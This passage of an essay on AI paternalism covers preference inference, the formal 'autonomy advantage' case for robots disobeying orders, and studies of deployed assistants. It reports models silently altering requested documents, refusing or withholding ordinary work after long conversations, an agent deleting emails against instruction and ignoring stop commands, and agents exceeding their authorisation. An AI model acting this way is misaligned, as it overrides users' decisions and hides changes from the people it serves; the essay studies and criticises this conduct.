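This answers the psychological complaint, but she could also become consistent by caring less about her health, and consistency alone does not determine which change she ought to make. *The Econ within or the Econ above* acknowledges this difficulty and proposes to use commonly accepted beliefs about welfare to address it. An assistant that did the same would again depend on the contestable assumptions. The article also treats corrected preferences as fallible evidence of what is good for someone, and denies that such evidence is enough to determine what we should do. Even if fruit would be better for her, persuading her may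 be wiser than handing her the fruit.

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel propose a more cautious method, which discards choices made when a person's attention or reasoning was impaired, then respects only the preferences that stay the same however the options are presented. Where preferences vary, the planner leaves the ambiguity unresolved. Thoma (2021) defends a version of this approach, provided that economists rethink why they measure welfare by people's preferences. An assistant that used this method would often have no estimate strong enough to weigh against a user's instruction.

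### Choices against written instructions

Inference may still be useful, because people are often bad at describing what they want and a record of their choices may help. Ellis and Huang tested this in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) with choices between lotteries, where what a person wants depends partly on how she feels about risk.

Each subject first chose between the lotteries in 13 pairs, then wrote free-form instructions for an AI agent that would choose for her in similar problems. She could review her choices as she wrote. She then chose between the lotteries in 13 new pairs herself, without knowing that the researchers would use these choices to score the agents. Her pay could depend on any of the agents' choices, which gave her a reason to write useful instructions. Of the 296 American adults who finished, Ellis and Huang excluded 6 whose instructions were uninformative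 and 23 who had pasted text into them, leaving 267.

Two agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 predicted each subject's new choices. The one that saw the subject's 13 earlier choices got 74% right, and the one that saw the subject's written instructions got 71%. An agent with no information about the subject got 65%. The difference between choices and instructions is statistically significant but small, and two suitably difficult past choices were enough to match the accuracy of the written instructions. When Claude wrote the instructions from a subject's past choices, an agent following them reached 73%, which suggests that the information can be put into words but people struggle to do it. Choices worked better for 46% of subjects and instructions for 28%, with the rest tied.

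The agent given subjects' choices had its clearest advantage over the agent given their instructions among subjects who showed certain well-known biases. Someone may prefer a smaller prize for certain over an 80% chance of a larger one, but then prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize over a 25% chance of the smaller one. Standard decision theory counts this switch as inconsistent. Ellis and Huang gave subjects four opportunities to show such patterns. The two agents did about equally well for subjects who showed none. With each additional pattern, accuracy fell by 4.1 percentage points for the agent with instructions but only 2.6 for the agent with choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that these subjects have more complicated preferences, which show up more easily in choices than in words.

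The experiment scored agents on how well they predicted what a subject would do, inconsistencies included, so an agent that "corrected" her bias would often have lost points. It compares two ways of predicting her revealed preferences and doesn't measure which comes closer to her informed preferences, so the result isn't a case for overriding her instructions. Those instructions were also general guidance for decisions she hadn't yet seen. The experiment didn't include orders about a particular option, such as "Book the 6 a.m. flight."

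The figures also suggest that when a person's past choices conflict with her instructions, an assistant that followed the choices would be right only slightly more than half the time. The two agents disagreed on 25% of the choices. Each choice was between two lotteries, so exactly one agent was right in each disagreement. Since the agent with choices was about three points more accurate overall, it must have been right in roughly 14 of every 25 disagreements, and the agent with instructions in the other 11.

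Current models do not seem to have a single built-in rule for conflicts between a user's written instructions and her record. Given both, Claude sided with the instructions in 67% of its conflicts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 49% of its own. When people were asked which agent should choose for them, 56% of those for whom it made a difference picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than chance. So a user who lets an assistant follow her record instead of her words may not know whether that will serve her better.

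### Motives the user never stated

A lottery choice reveals little about why someone made it. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to infer people's motives from how they use their computers. Its example is a student who has ChatGPT do her homework although she wants to learn the subject. A system that studies only her habits would help her hand off more of her homework.

The method first uses language models to turn a record of what someone does, such as her chat history or several days of screenshots, into factual observations. One such observation is that a user asked ChatGPT for a rewrite and then rejected it as too pretentious. A model then groups observations from the same day that repeat or conflict with each other, and proposes a motive for each group. One observation can support several motives. Another pass compares the results across days to separate lasting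 patterns from passing ones.

Nine people rated 174 statements about themselves on a scale from −3 to 3. On whether they revealed something important about the person, statements about motives averaged 1.17, while an earlier system's more factual statements averaged −0.37. The statements about motives scored lower on accuracy, 1.30 against 1.72, but the difference wasn't statistically significant in so small a sample. Another participant, who rated the system's proposals in a second test, said a therapist would need several meetings to reach one of its conclusions.

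These ratings are encouraging but hard to interpret, because people readily accept flattering or vague descriptions of their character, and the study didn't test whether participants would have rated insights about somebody else just as highly. Zhao and colleagues also report errors of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann's result would lead us to expect. The system inferred that one man's cooking with friends competed with his research and that this was bad for him. He agreed that the two competed but not that this was a problem, though he briefly wondered whether cooking too much had put his life in disarray. Screenshots of how he spent his time couldn't establish that the conflict was bad for him without an assumption about how he ought to spend it.

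The second test used the inferred motives to guide an agent. Twelve other people rated 140 proposed actions on a seven-point scale, half from this agent and half from one that knew only the context of the task. Actions guided by motives scored 4.60 for addressing the person's underlying needs, compared with 3.84 for the others, and both averaged 4.87 for immediate usefulness. The agent only made proposals, which users could decline. When a user was preparing a research presentation, for example, it offered to generate practice questions from her committee. Zhao and colleagues mention paternalism as a risk and suggest letting users edit proposals or supply the first idea. The ratings are good evidence for using inferred motives to make suggestions, but they provide no evidence that an agent should act on those motives when they conflict with what the person has said.

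### Patients who can't decide

The hardest case for the distinction between evidence and decision is a patient who is unconscious or too ill to choose, so someone else must decide about her treatment. Doctors usually ask relatives what she would have wanted, but the relatives may guess wrong.

In *Use of a Patient Preference Predictor to Help Make Medical Decisions for Incapacitated Patients* (2014), Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed software that would predict which treatment an incapacitated patient would most likely prefer, based on her characteristics and on data about the preferences of people who share them. They want relatives and doctors to use the prediction when they decide together, partly to spare relatives some of the burden.

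Critics object that a prediction of this kind fails to respect the patient's autonomy even if it is more accurate than her family's guesses, because it draws on facts about other people. She may hold the same preference for different reasons, or not hold it at all. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Brian Earp and colleagues respond to this objection by proposing to adapt a language model to material from the patient's own life, such as her earlier treatment decisions. They argue that this could be more accurate for the individual and would reflect her own values and reasons more directly. They present it as technically feasible rather than as a system that hospitals already use.

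Personal data improve the evidence, but somebody still has to decide what counts as an error in it. Infante and colleagues discuss a method designed for a doctor who must choose for an unconscious patient and has only her contradictory answers to an earlier survey. The method estimates how she distorts probabilities and how strongly she reacts to losses, removes both effects, and chooses by the "corrected" preferences. Suppose she gave a small risk of death more weight than standard decision theory allows. The correction would remove the extra weight, although she may have thought about that risk for years and given it that weight deliberately.

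Another objection is that the patient might care more about who decides than about getting the treatment she would have chosen. She may prefer her husband's mistaken choice to a program's accurate one. Rid and Wendler's arrangement partly answers this objection, since her husband still takes part in the decision and the software advises him. Hospitals could also ask people in advance whether they would want such a prediction used. Any written instructions she has left are decisions as well as evidence of what she wants, though they would be harder to apply if they conflicted with her later wishes.

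If she has left no instructions and named nobody to decide for her, relatives or doctors would also have to guess what she wants. Using software then overrides no decision of hers, and the case for using the best available evidence is strong. But if she wakes up able to decide, her doctors ask her. If she refuses the treatment that the software was 95% sure she would choose, they don't give it to her.

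## The formal case for disobeying an order

The doctors who defer to their patient when she wakes may give up some accuracy, since the software was probably right about what she wanted. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves that a machine that always obeys can have a similar disadvantage. The paper, which Russell co-wrote, is the clearest case for disobedience that researchers on assistance games have made. If a person's orders sometimes fail to serve her own preferences, a robot that infers those preferences and acts on them can do better for her than one that simply follows her orders. "Robot" here covers any autonomous system, including a program that books flights.

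### Orders from someone who errs

In the model, a human and a robot face a series of situations. In each one, the human orders one of the available actions, and the robot chooses which to take. Both do well when the result suits the human's preferences, which only she knows. The robot has to learn them from her orders, whereas the off-switch game takes the robot's uncertainty about them as given.

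Each action $a$ has a list of features $\phi(a)$, numbers that describe it, such as how much rest a flight allows. Her preferences are a list of fixed weights $\theta$, one for each feature, and the value of an action to her is the weighted sum $\theta^\top\phi(a)$. In the version that Milli and colleagues mostly analyse, the robot's action doesn't affect which situation comes next, so the robot only has to do as well as it can in each situation.

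She knows her weights but may still order the wrong action. A noisily rational person gives the order $o$ with probability

$$P(o \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta^\top\phi(o)/\beta}}{\sum_a e^{\theta^\top\phi(a)/\beta}}.$$

The number $\beta$ measures how erratic she is. When it is close to 0, she nearly always orders the best action, and when it is very large, her orders are close to random. In between, she makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones.

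The robot's obedience is the probability that its $n$th action, $a_n$, is the one she ordered, $o_n$:

$$O_n = P(a_n = o_n).$$

Its expected gain over simply obeying is

$$\Delta_n = \mathbb{E}\left[\theta^\top\phi(a_n) - \theta^\top\phi(o_n)\right].$$

Milli and colleagues call this gain the "autonomy advantage". "Autonomy" here means the robot's independence from her orders, not her control over her own life. A robot that always obeys has a gain of zero, so a robot with a positive gain must sometimes disobey.

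### Three flights

Suppose the robot is choosing between three flights for a user who cares about only two features, time with her sister and rest. It considers two possibilities: she gives time a weight of 2 and rest a weight of 1, or the reverse.

| Flight | Time with sister | Rest | Value if time matters more | Value if rest matters more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 a.m. | 3 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| 8 a.m. | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
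| 10 a.m. | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

Let $\beta$ be about 1.44, so each extra point of value doubles the chance that she orders a flight. If rest matters more, she orders the 10 a.m. flight with probability 4/7, the 8 a.m. with probability 2/7 and the 6 a.m. with probability 1/7. If time matters more, she orders the 6 a.m. flight with probability 4/7 and the 10 a.m. with probability 1/7.

The robot at first treats both possibilities as equally likely. On her first two trips she orders the 10 a.m. flight. Each of these orders is four times as likely if rest matters more to her, so the odds that it does rise to 16 to 1. On the third trip she orders the 6 a.m. flight, which is four times as likely if time matters more. The odds fall to 4 to 1, so the robot still puts the probability that rest matters more at 80%.

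If the robot obeys, the expected value to her is $0.8 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 7 = 5.4$. If it books the 10 a.m. flight instead, the expected value is $0.8 \times 7 + 0.2 \times 5 = 6.6$. So it disobeys, for an expected gain of 1.2 points. If she had ordered the 6 a.m. flight on her first trip, the robot would have booked it, because that order would have been its only evidence.

### Why the best robot never expects to lose

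The best robot in the model takes all the orders it has received, $h$, including the latest, and works out the average of the weights it still considers possible, $\bar\theta = \mathbb{E}[\theta \mid h]$. It then takes the action with the highest value under those average weights. Her order is one of the actions on offer, so

$$\max_a \bar\theta^\top\phi(a) \geq \bar\theta^\top\phi(o_n).$$

The robot can always obey the human, and it does something else only when it expects that to be better for her. The expected gain from letting it disobey is therefore never negative. This is true almost by definition, since someone free to pick the best-looking item on a list can't expect to do worse than someone who has to take a particular item. But the expectation is the robot's own, and it matches actual outcomes on average only if the robot started with reasonable beliefs about her and has the right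 account of her errors.

Milli and colleagues also prove that the best robot is fully obedient if and only if the human never errs. If she never errs, every set of weights that fits her orders makes her latest order the best action, so the average over those weights does too. If she keeps making mistakes, the robot may obey her for some time, but its estimate approaches her true weights as orders accumulate, provided it didn't rule them out at the start. Eventually it can recognise mistaken orders and will disobey some of them.

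In the flight example, suppose rest does matter more and the robot has become sure of it, so it books the 10 a.m. flight every time. She orders that flight on four trips out of seven, so the robot's obedience settles at 57%, and its gain averages 4/7 of a point per trip. In general, obedience falls in the long run to the share of a person's orders that were right, and the gain rises to the most that anyone could achieve by correcting that person. The gain ends up larger for a more erratic person, but it takes longer to reach that level because their orders are weaker evidence of what they want.

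Simulation results matched the theorems' predictions. The simulations used 10 actions, 10 features, a $\beta$ of 2, and weights and features drawn at random from a normal distribution. The robot used the maximum likelihood estimate, the weights that would have made her orders so far most probable. Averaging over possible weights instead can take a great deal of computing.

### When the robot is wrong about her

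Milli and colleagues think a robot's model of something as complicated as human preferences is "almost certain" to be incorrect, and they examine what happens when it is.

The robot may misjudge how erratic she is. Suppose it starts with odds of 3 to 1 that rest matters more, because it does for most travellers, and she orders the 6 a.m. flight. With the right value of $\beta$, the order moves the odds by a factor of four, to 4 to 3 in favour of time, and the robot obeys. But if it wrongly believes that an extra point of value makes her only 1.5 times as likely to order a flight, the order moves the odds by a factor of $1.5^2 = 2.25$. That leaves them at 4 to 3 in favour of rest, and the robot books the later flight. In general, a robot that underrates someone's rationality disobeys her too often, and one that overrates it obeys her too often (Hadfield-Menell, 2021, *The Principal-Agent Alignment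 Problem in Artificial Intelligence*). Quong objected that paternalists hold a low opinion of other people's judgment, and when that opinion is mistaken, the person also gets worse outcomes.

A robot that uses the maximum likelihood estimate doesn't have this problem. Misjudging $\beta$ multiplies all of its estimated weights by the same number, so the same action still ranks highest. As long as its designers cap the size of the weights at some large number, it also follows a new user's first order whenever any weights would make that order the best one, and no other robot that acts on estimated weights is more obedient to a first order. These are reasons to prefer it to the "optimal" robot, which is optimal only when its model is right.

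A robot can also be wrong about whether a person is trying to teach it. If she is, her choices carry more information, and the robot can learn more by taking that into account. But Milli and Dragan prove in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that taking her behaviour literally is the safer assumption when the robot might have the wrong model of her.

These are errors about how she chooses. It is much worse for the robot to leave out something she cares about. The 8 a.m. flight in the table shows why. If time and rest have exactly equal weights, all three flights tie. With any other weights, either the 6 a.m. or the 10 a.m. flight is better than the 8 a.m. one. Since no weights make the 8 a.m. flight the single best choice, the robot will not book it except to break a tie, however often she orders it. (Milli and colleagues give an example of the same shape, three actions with the features $[-1,-1]$,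 $[0,0]$ and $[1,1]$, in which the robot never follows an order for the middle one.)

But she may have a good reason for wanting the 8 a.m. flight. It may be the cheapest, for example. A robot with no feature for price cannot represent this reason, so it treats the order as a mistake and corrects it, and it will do the same on later trips.

In the simulations, a robot with missing features disobeyed more than it should have, and its gain could be negative, meaning that its owner would have been better off with a robot that simply obeyed. In the extreme case, a robot that models only one feature can choose only the action with the most or the least of that feature, so if there are ten actions, it will never follow an order to take any of the other eight.

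Superfluous features have the opposite effect: they give the robot more ways to explain an order, so it obeys more than it would with a correct model. This hurts her early on, because the robot carries out mistaken orders it could have caught. Hadfield-Menell tracks both faults over time. After ten orders, both reduce the value the robot achieves. After a hundred, superfluous features no longer cause a loss, because the robot has learned to ignore them. The robot with missing features still wrongly overrules her, and more orders don't help because its model can't represent what it is missing.

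*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) looks at incomplete objectives more generally. Hadfield-Menell's summary in the dissertation is that, under fairly general conditions, optimising any fixed but incomplete account of someone's preferences eventually makes her arbitrarily worse off. This happens because what the account includes competes for resources with what it leaves out. An assistant that pursued only her rest and her time with her sister might spend all her money on them.

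It is uncertain how far this applies to current assistants. A language model has no fixed list of ten features, and its training data surely includes the fact that people like cheap flights. But it usually lacks some fact about this trip, for example that the sister has a hospital appointment at noon and wants company. The effect would probably be similar, because an order looks like a mistake when the assistant doesn't know the reason for it.

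### Ten obeyed orders

Milli and colleagues propose a test that a robot can run on itself. For a trial period, the robot obeys every order, whatever its estimates. For each order, it also checks whether it would have obeyed if that order had been the first it ever received. A robot that uses the maximum likelihood estimate should pass nearly every time, because it follows any first order that some set of weights could explain, and orders that no weights could explain should be rare. If it fails too often, its list of features is probably incomplete, and it keeps obeying. Otherwise, it starts to act on its estimates.

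With a trial of ten orders, this robot did better than one without a trial in the simulations where features were missing, and matched it where none were. The check depends on a property specific to the maximum likelihood estimate, and Milli and colleagues don't know of an equally simple check for the "optimal" robot.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, take a related approach with a robot arm. Someone pushes the arm down because she wants it to carry cups close to the table, but the robot's model doesn't include distance from the table. The robot estimates how well any of its hypotheses explains the push, rather than assuming that one must be right. If none explains it well, the robot assigns low confidence to its interpretation and changes its estimate of her preferences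 only slightly.

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge a basic limit on such checks. Sometimes the model leaves out something a person wants but still explains her behaviour fairly well, so the robot mistakes the remaining discrepancy for slight noise. This happens more often with a richer model, and the robot then needs much more input to reveal the gap. Milli and colleagues also advise giving the robot too many features rather than too few. The extra features make it more obedient, but they could also make it harder for the robot to detect what is still missing.

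Milli and colleagues eventually want robots that decide intelligently when to follow orders, but until then they advise designers to make robots err on the side of obedience. This advice is more cautious than the theorem alone would suggest, though the simulations with missing features justify it.

### What the theorem leaves out

In this model, an action's value depends on what the robot does, not on what she told it to do. If rest matters more to her, the 10 a.m. flight is worth 7 points whether she ordered it or ordered a different flight and found this one in her inbox. The model deducts nothing for overruling her, so the theorem can't answer the objection that the assistant wrongs her by overriding her order even if its estimate is correct. The theorem shows that obedience can lead to worse outcomes, which a critic of paternalism can readily accept. Designers could add a weight for having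 her orders followed, though it is unclear whether that would respect her right to decide.

The measure of obedience also overstates how obedient the robot is, because it counts any match between order and action. Once the robot is sure of her weights, her orders make no difference to what it does. It would book the 10 a.m. flight even if she ordered the 6 a.m. one or said nothing. The 57% figure is only how often her orders happen to match the robot's choice. Relational theorists who object to any power to overrule her would say that she controls none of these bookings, including the ones that match her orders.

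The model also doesn't let the robot ask. It compares a robot that acts on its estimates only with one that obeys blindly, so a proof that the first does better doesn't show that it would do better than a robot that checks with her first. On the third trip in the example, suppose the robot reminds her that she usually picks later flights, and she then chooses correctly. The expected value is 7, compared with 6.6 for booking the 10 a.m. flight without asking. Asking is therefore better unless the delay and annoyance reduce the value by more than 0.4 points. However, she might err again after the reminder or be asleep when it arrives.

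The set-up also assumes that she has settled weights and knows them. If she has no preference between the flights until she picks one, as Infante and colleagues think can happen, the robot has no standard for correcting her. The formula for noisy rationality is also a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because it fixes in advance which orders count as errors. Milli and colleagues accept that people aren't really noisily rational and call for work on other models.

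### The child and the car

Milli and colleagues motivate their argument with two situations in a self-driving car. They think the car should certainly let its owner take over when she tries to because it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child take over by accidentally turning on the manual driving mode.

Nearly everyone will agree that the car should disobey the child, but for reasons that have little to do with the theorem. A child has no authority to decide who drives, so the car isn't overruling anyone entitled to choose. She pressed the switch by accident, so she hasn't decided anything. Other people on the road are in danger, so the car isn't acting only for her good. There may also be no time to ask. A lock on the switch would solve the problem without any need to infer preferences.

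A competent adult might switch the car to manual on an empty road because she enjoys driving. The car has inferred from her record that she cares a lot about safety, and it drives more safely than she does. By the theorem's reasoning, it should keep control whenever it expects that to suit her better. Agreeing about the child's case gives us no reason to accept this conclusion about the adult.

Guide dogs are a better precedent for disobedience towards competent adults. A dog will refuse an order to step into the road if a car is coming. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models this with a leader who proposes actions and a follower that can obey or refuse. The leader can recognise actions that reach her goal, but among the others only the follower can tell which are harmful. It scores a point for refusing a harmful order and loses one for refusing any other, so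 its best strategy is to refuse only harmful orders. The follower never has to estimate what she really wants, because it disobeys based on a fact she doesn't know. When it refuses, nothing happens, and she can propose something else.

In this model, the follower scores by refusing harmful orders, so it does best in what Hornig and Mirsky call a "safety trap", where the leader stays unharmed but can never reach her goal. She can avoid such traps by insisting on actions that lead to the goal, if a safe route exists. Another weakness is that the model assumes the follower is always right about what is harmful.

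A machine can also object early, while the order is still safe to follow. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, describes a guide robot whose handler asks for a turn that is safe but leads towards a crossing she can't safely navigate. The robot can immediately propose a different route that still gets her to her destination. In Mirsky's scheme, a machine that detects a conflict between an order and its standing commitments may suggest an alternative or ask what the person meant, and it may override the order only if that is necessary to prevent harm. An assistant that objects to the 6 a.m. booking could likewise suggest an alternative or ask what the user meant, but an early start is hardly the kind of harm that would justify overriding the order.

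The owner in the snow is the harder case for the theorem. If the car is driving too fast, its model probably gives too little weight to snow, or leaves it out. The car would then use the same faulty model to judge her attempt to take over, and might well conclude that she was making a mistake.

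## What current assistants do when they think the user is mistaken

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a document on how their models should behave. Both cover cases where a user seems to be making a mistake, and neither allows the assistant to secretly change what the user asked for. In tests, current models sometimes do so anyway, though often for reasons that have little to do with helping the user.

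### The written rules

The December 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes the assistant as a tool for empowering people, with the goal of maximising users' autonomy as far as safety allows. Under the spec, the assistant should follow the spirit of an instruction as well as the letter. If it thinks an instruction may not serve the user's broader goals, it should say so, but respect her wishes if she still wants to go ahead. When acting for her, it must also stay within a scope she has agreed to.

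Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) is similar, but under it, Claude should also care about the user's long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic. The user has the right to decide matters within her own life, and if she wants help with something legal that endangers only herself, Claude should generally lean towards her autonomy. Claude should read requests neither too literally nor too liberally. For example, a programmer who asks it to fix one bug probably wants to hear about any others it notices, but hasn't necessarily asked it to fix them. If Claude disagrees with how she wants the bug fixed, it can object but should then try her way. It may decline a task, but it must say so rather than secretly hand over weakened work.

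Under either document, an assistant could remind the user that she has regretted early flights, and should then book the 6 a.m. one if she still wants it. Neither document supports booking the 10 a.m. flight without telling her. They differ slightly on when to remind her. OpenAI's rule refers to her broader goals, so the assistant needs some sign that she wants to be rested on this trip. Anthropic's gives Claude a reason to mention tiredness even if she has never treated rest as a goal.

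The instruction to read intent is harder to apply. If she writes "get me there in good time", the assistant has to choose a flight, and it can sensibly use her past regrets as a guide. If she names the 6 a.m. flight, those regrets justify a warning at most. Many requests fall between these cases, and both companies leave them to the model's judgment.

### Silent changes to business documents

*I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) measured how often models alter a user's instructions without saying so. AlShikh gave 15 models the same 145 lawful, clear work orders from 12 areas of business (2,175 runs in total). The tasks included drafting payment terms that the user had already negotiated, writing an HR policy and updating a company's internal software. By AlShikh's standard, a model should either write what the user asked for or keep its suggested changes clearly separate from the main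 draft. Claude Opus 5.5 silently overrode the instructions in 62 of the 145 cases (42.8%) and was one of two models whose results differed greatly from the rest.

AlShikh appears to be Waseem Alshikh, who, according to Contrary Research, co-founded the company Writer in 2020 and became its chief technology officer. Writer sells businesses its own language models, which compete with Anthropic's. The figures may still be right, but someone without a stake in the result needs to check them.

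A high rate of silent changes also doesn't show why a model made them. Suppose a user asks for a 2% monthly penalty on late payments and the model writes 1%. The change would be paternalistic if it was meant to protect her from a lawsuit over the higher rate. But it might instead have been meant to spare the customer who has to pay, or the model might have reproduced the milder terms common in its training data. In all three cases she gets a contract she didn't ask for and may not notice the change.

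The motive is just as unclear in a dispute between Anthropic and Keeper, a matchmaking company. Mint's *Anthropic reacts as Claude accused of altering AI matchmaking startup's code* reports that Keeper's chief executive, Jake Kozloski, accused Claude of writing rules that made the app ignore members' stated preferences about skin tone, which he said affected about 6.5% of members. Edwin Arbus of Anthropic denied that Claude had been trained to sabotage work and said some of the reports resembled "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it has made for itself during a long task. If Kozloski's account is right, Claude's rules overrode what members said they wanted, but a worry about discrimination would explain this at least as well as concern for their own good.

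### When past conversations outweigh the latest instruction

Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, studied what happens when a user changes her mind after a long conversation. Yang uses the term "relational schema lock-in" for the failure in which an assistant lets its accumulated understanding of a user override her current instruction without her permission.

Yang first collected public reports of this behaviour. In one, a user asked an assistant for one more image prompt and called it a final attempt. The assistant listed the images the user had already tried that day, pointed out that the user had called several of those final too, said the user was procrastinating, and refused. This is fairly clear paternalism on Quong's account, because the assistant withheld help out of a low opinion of the user's self-control. Yang selected these reports from thousands of search results,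 so they can't show how common the behaviour is.

In a controlled test, Yang had six models advise a simulated executive who had removed a senior employee, Alex, four months earlier. Over ten rounds of conversation, the executive either defended the decision, expressed doubts but kept returning to it, or came to regret it. The executive then reversed course without giving a reason. After the first two kinds of conversation, the executive asked for a letter offering Alex full reinstatement. After the third, the executive asked for an announcement ruling out Alex's return. Yang ran each kind of conversation 15 times per model.

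In a second test, a founder spent ten rounds working through concerns about going public, then concluded that the company should stay private and asked for an email informing the board of the decision. The table shows the results of both tests.

| Model | Alex documents written, of 45 | Of those, with unrequested changes | Board emails: faithful / altered / withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 3 | 0 / 0 / 15 |
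| Kimi K2.6 | 26 | 9 | 0 / 1 / 14 |
| GLM-5 | 34 | 13 | 7 / 8 / 0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 | 29 | 1 / 3 / 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44 | 8 | 1 / 11 / 3 |
| GPT-5.5 (GPT-5.4 for the emails) | 45 | 9 | 0 / 13 / 2 |

The earlier conversation affected whether the models wrote the documents. When Yang gave five of the models the Alex requests without any prior conversation, they wrote all 130 documents. After the conversations, the six models failed to deliver 73 of 270. In 24 of those cases the model refused outright, and in the other 49 it withheld the document while questioning the decision, often promising to write it once the executive had explained or reconsidered. Nearly all of those 49 responses cited something about the executive, usually an earlier statement or commitment.

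It is less clear that the models were protecting the executive from a mistake. Reinstating Alex affects Alex and the company, and a model could object for their sake. Kimi and GLM wrote 29 of the 30 announcements ruling out Alex's return but often resisted the reinstatement letter, so they seem to have had a view about the personnel decision itself. Claude resisted in both directions, which looks more like loyalty to the executive's earlier position. It may also have suspected that the executive didn't mean the abrupt reversal. A human colleague would probably ask about the reversal too, but could write the letter and put the question below it.

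When the executive then asked the models that had written the letters whether there was anything else worth hearing, they gave a view based on the earlier conversation in 268 of 270 cases. GPT-5.5 wrote every document and gave a view every time. A model can therefore have reasons to disagree and still do the work, which roughly matches both companies' rules.

Some of the unrequested changes are also hard to interpret. Most of DeepSeek's were apologies or conciliatory phrases in letters to Alex, where many people would expect an apology. The changes to the board emails are more serious because they replaced the founder's decision to stay private with a pause, a delay or a plan to go public later. Only 9 of the 90 responses faithfully carried out the decision. The models may have misread the founder, who had just changed course, as still undecided, but then they should have asked.

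Users may not notice changes like these. Yang had 360 American adults manage a fictional investment, write a letter supporting it with an AI assistant whose replies were scripted, and later tell the assistant to write a letter cancelling it. When the assistant obeyed, 53 of 60 people sent the cancellation. When it instead wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the difference, 45 of 60 sent that letter. Participants given the altered letter were no more likely to feel that the assistant had questioned their decision than those whose assistant obeyed.

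Of the 45 people who sent the wrong letter, 34 said afterwards that they wanted a suspension and 11 said they still wanted to cancel. Yang asked only after they had sent it, so we can't tell whether the 34 had changed their minds beforehand or were going along with what they had done. Many participants weren't firmly committed to their original decision, since even among the 60 whose assistant obeyed, 26 ended up preferring a suspension.

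Asking first also had a drawback. When the assistant offered a choice between hearing its view and proceeding directly, 60.7% of people sent the cancellation, compared with 88.3% when it obeyed. Some of those who didn't send it may have been glad of the pause, but an assistant that asks before every email would be annoying.

A user can also authorise an assistant to hold her to an earlier decision. One programmer in Yang's collection wanted to learn a project's design independently and told an assistant at the start not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for complete code, the assistant declined, and the programmer was delighted. Premise 3 of the objection to overriding, that the user hasn't agreed to such corrections, is much weaker here because the programmer had set the rule that the assistant followed.

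Without a rule for which instruction to follow, the assistant has to guess. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) tested five small and mid-sized models on pairs of conflicting instructions with no stated priority. The models often recognised the conflict when asked directly, but they rarely mentioned it while doing the task and frequently favoured one side. They might guess correctly what the user meant, but the user wouldn't know they had guessed.

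### Acting beyond what the user allowed

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an AI agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she approved. It started deleting emails anyway, and she couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to her computer.

SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) gives a likely cause. Yue's inbox was much larger than the one she had tested the agent on, and the software appears to have dropped her instruction to wait when it condensed the mail to fit the model's working memory. So the agent had probably lost the instruction rather than decided that she would be better off without those emails. That doesn't explain why it kept going after she told it to stop. It later replied that it remembered her rule and had violated it, but a model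 can produce a plausible confession without access to what caused its earlier behaviour.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured this kind of overstepping more systematically. They expanded 44 documented cases of agents exceeding a user's instructions into 286 tasks. For each task they specified the user's instruction, what would count as completing it, and one or more unauthorised actions that the agent could take but didn't need in order to finish the task. The agent could also consult a simulated user, who answered questions but didn't volunteer the limits.

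Four models ran every task at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses (a harness is the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step). The agent took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. Rates ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its best configuration to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in its worst. The overall rate was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%).

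Zhang and colleagues say a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one of them. Their data don't support that generalization, because they built the tasks around situations that had led agents to overstep before. The rate might be much lower for everyday tasks. But they counted only the actions they had specified in advance, so they would have missed any other overstepping in the same runs.

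In one task, the user let an agent consult a forum about a programming error. The agent used her account to post a reply containing sensitive code, then gave her the correct fix. While looking for a quarterly target, another agent went beyond its own workspace and read a private finance file. Neither agent needed to think the user was mistaken. Both appear to have pursued their tasks further than the user had allowed, which isn't paternalistic under Dworkin's conditions because they weren't acting for her good.

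A user can object to losing control over a decision even if no other harm follows. Agents overstepped in 19.8% of runs on tasks where the unauthorised action did no direct damage to safety or privacy. Zhang and colleagues count these as failures because the user had not handed over that decision. Groll's argument about who may act for a competent adult's good is similar in structure, but the objection here applies whether or not the agent is acting for the user's good.

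Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. The agents chose when to ask, so the difference doesn't prove that asking prevented mistakes. The simulated user was also always available, refused every unauthorised proposal and never got tired of questions.

*Overeager Coding Agents* offers more direct evidence that a plain instruction can help. In an experiment from the study, described in Playtech.ro's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code*, researchers removed one sentence telling Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to get the user's consent. The share of runs in which the agent went beyond the request rose from 0% to 17.1%. Without the sentence, the agent had to guess how much of the surrounding work the user wanted done, and it sometimes overestimated.

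### When obedience is the failure

Literal compliance can also harm the user. Suppose she types "6 a.m." when she means to book a 6 p.m. flight, and her calendar shows a meeting near home at noon. An assistant that books the morning flight without mentioning the meeting has followed her order, but has probably charged her for a flight she can't take. It should have pointed out the conflict first. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users to please them, makes this silence more likely.

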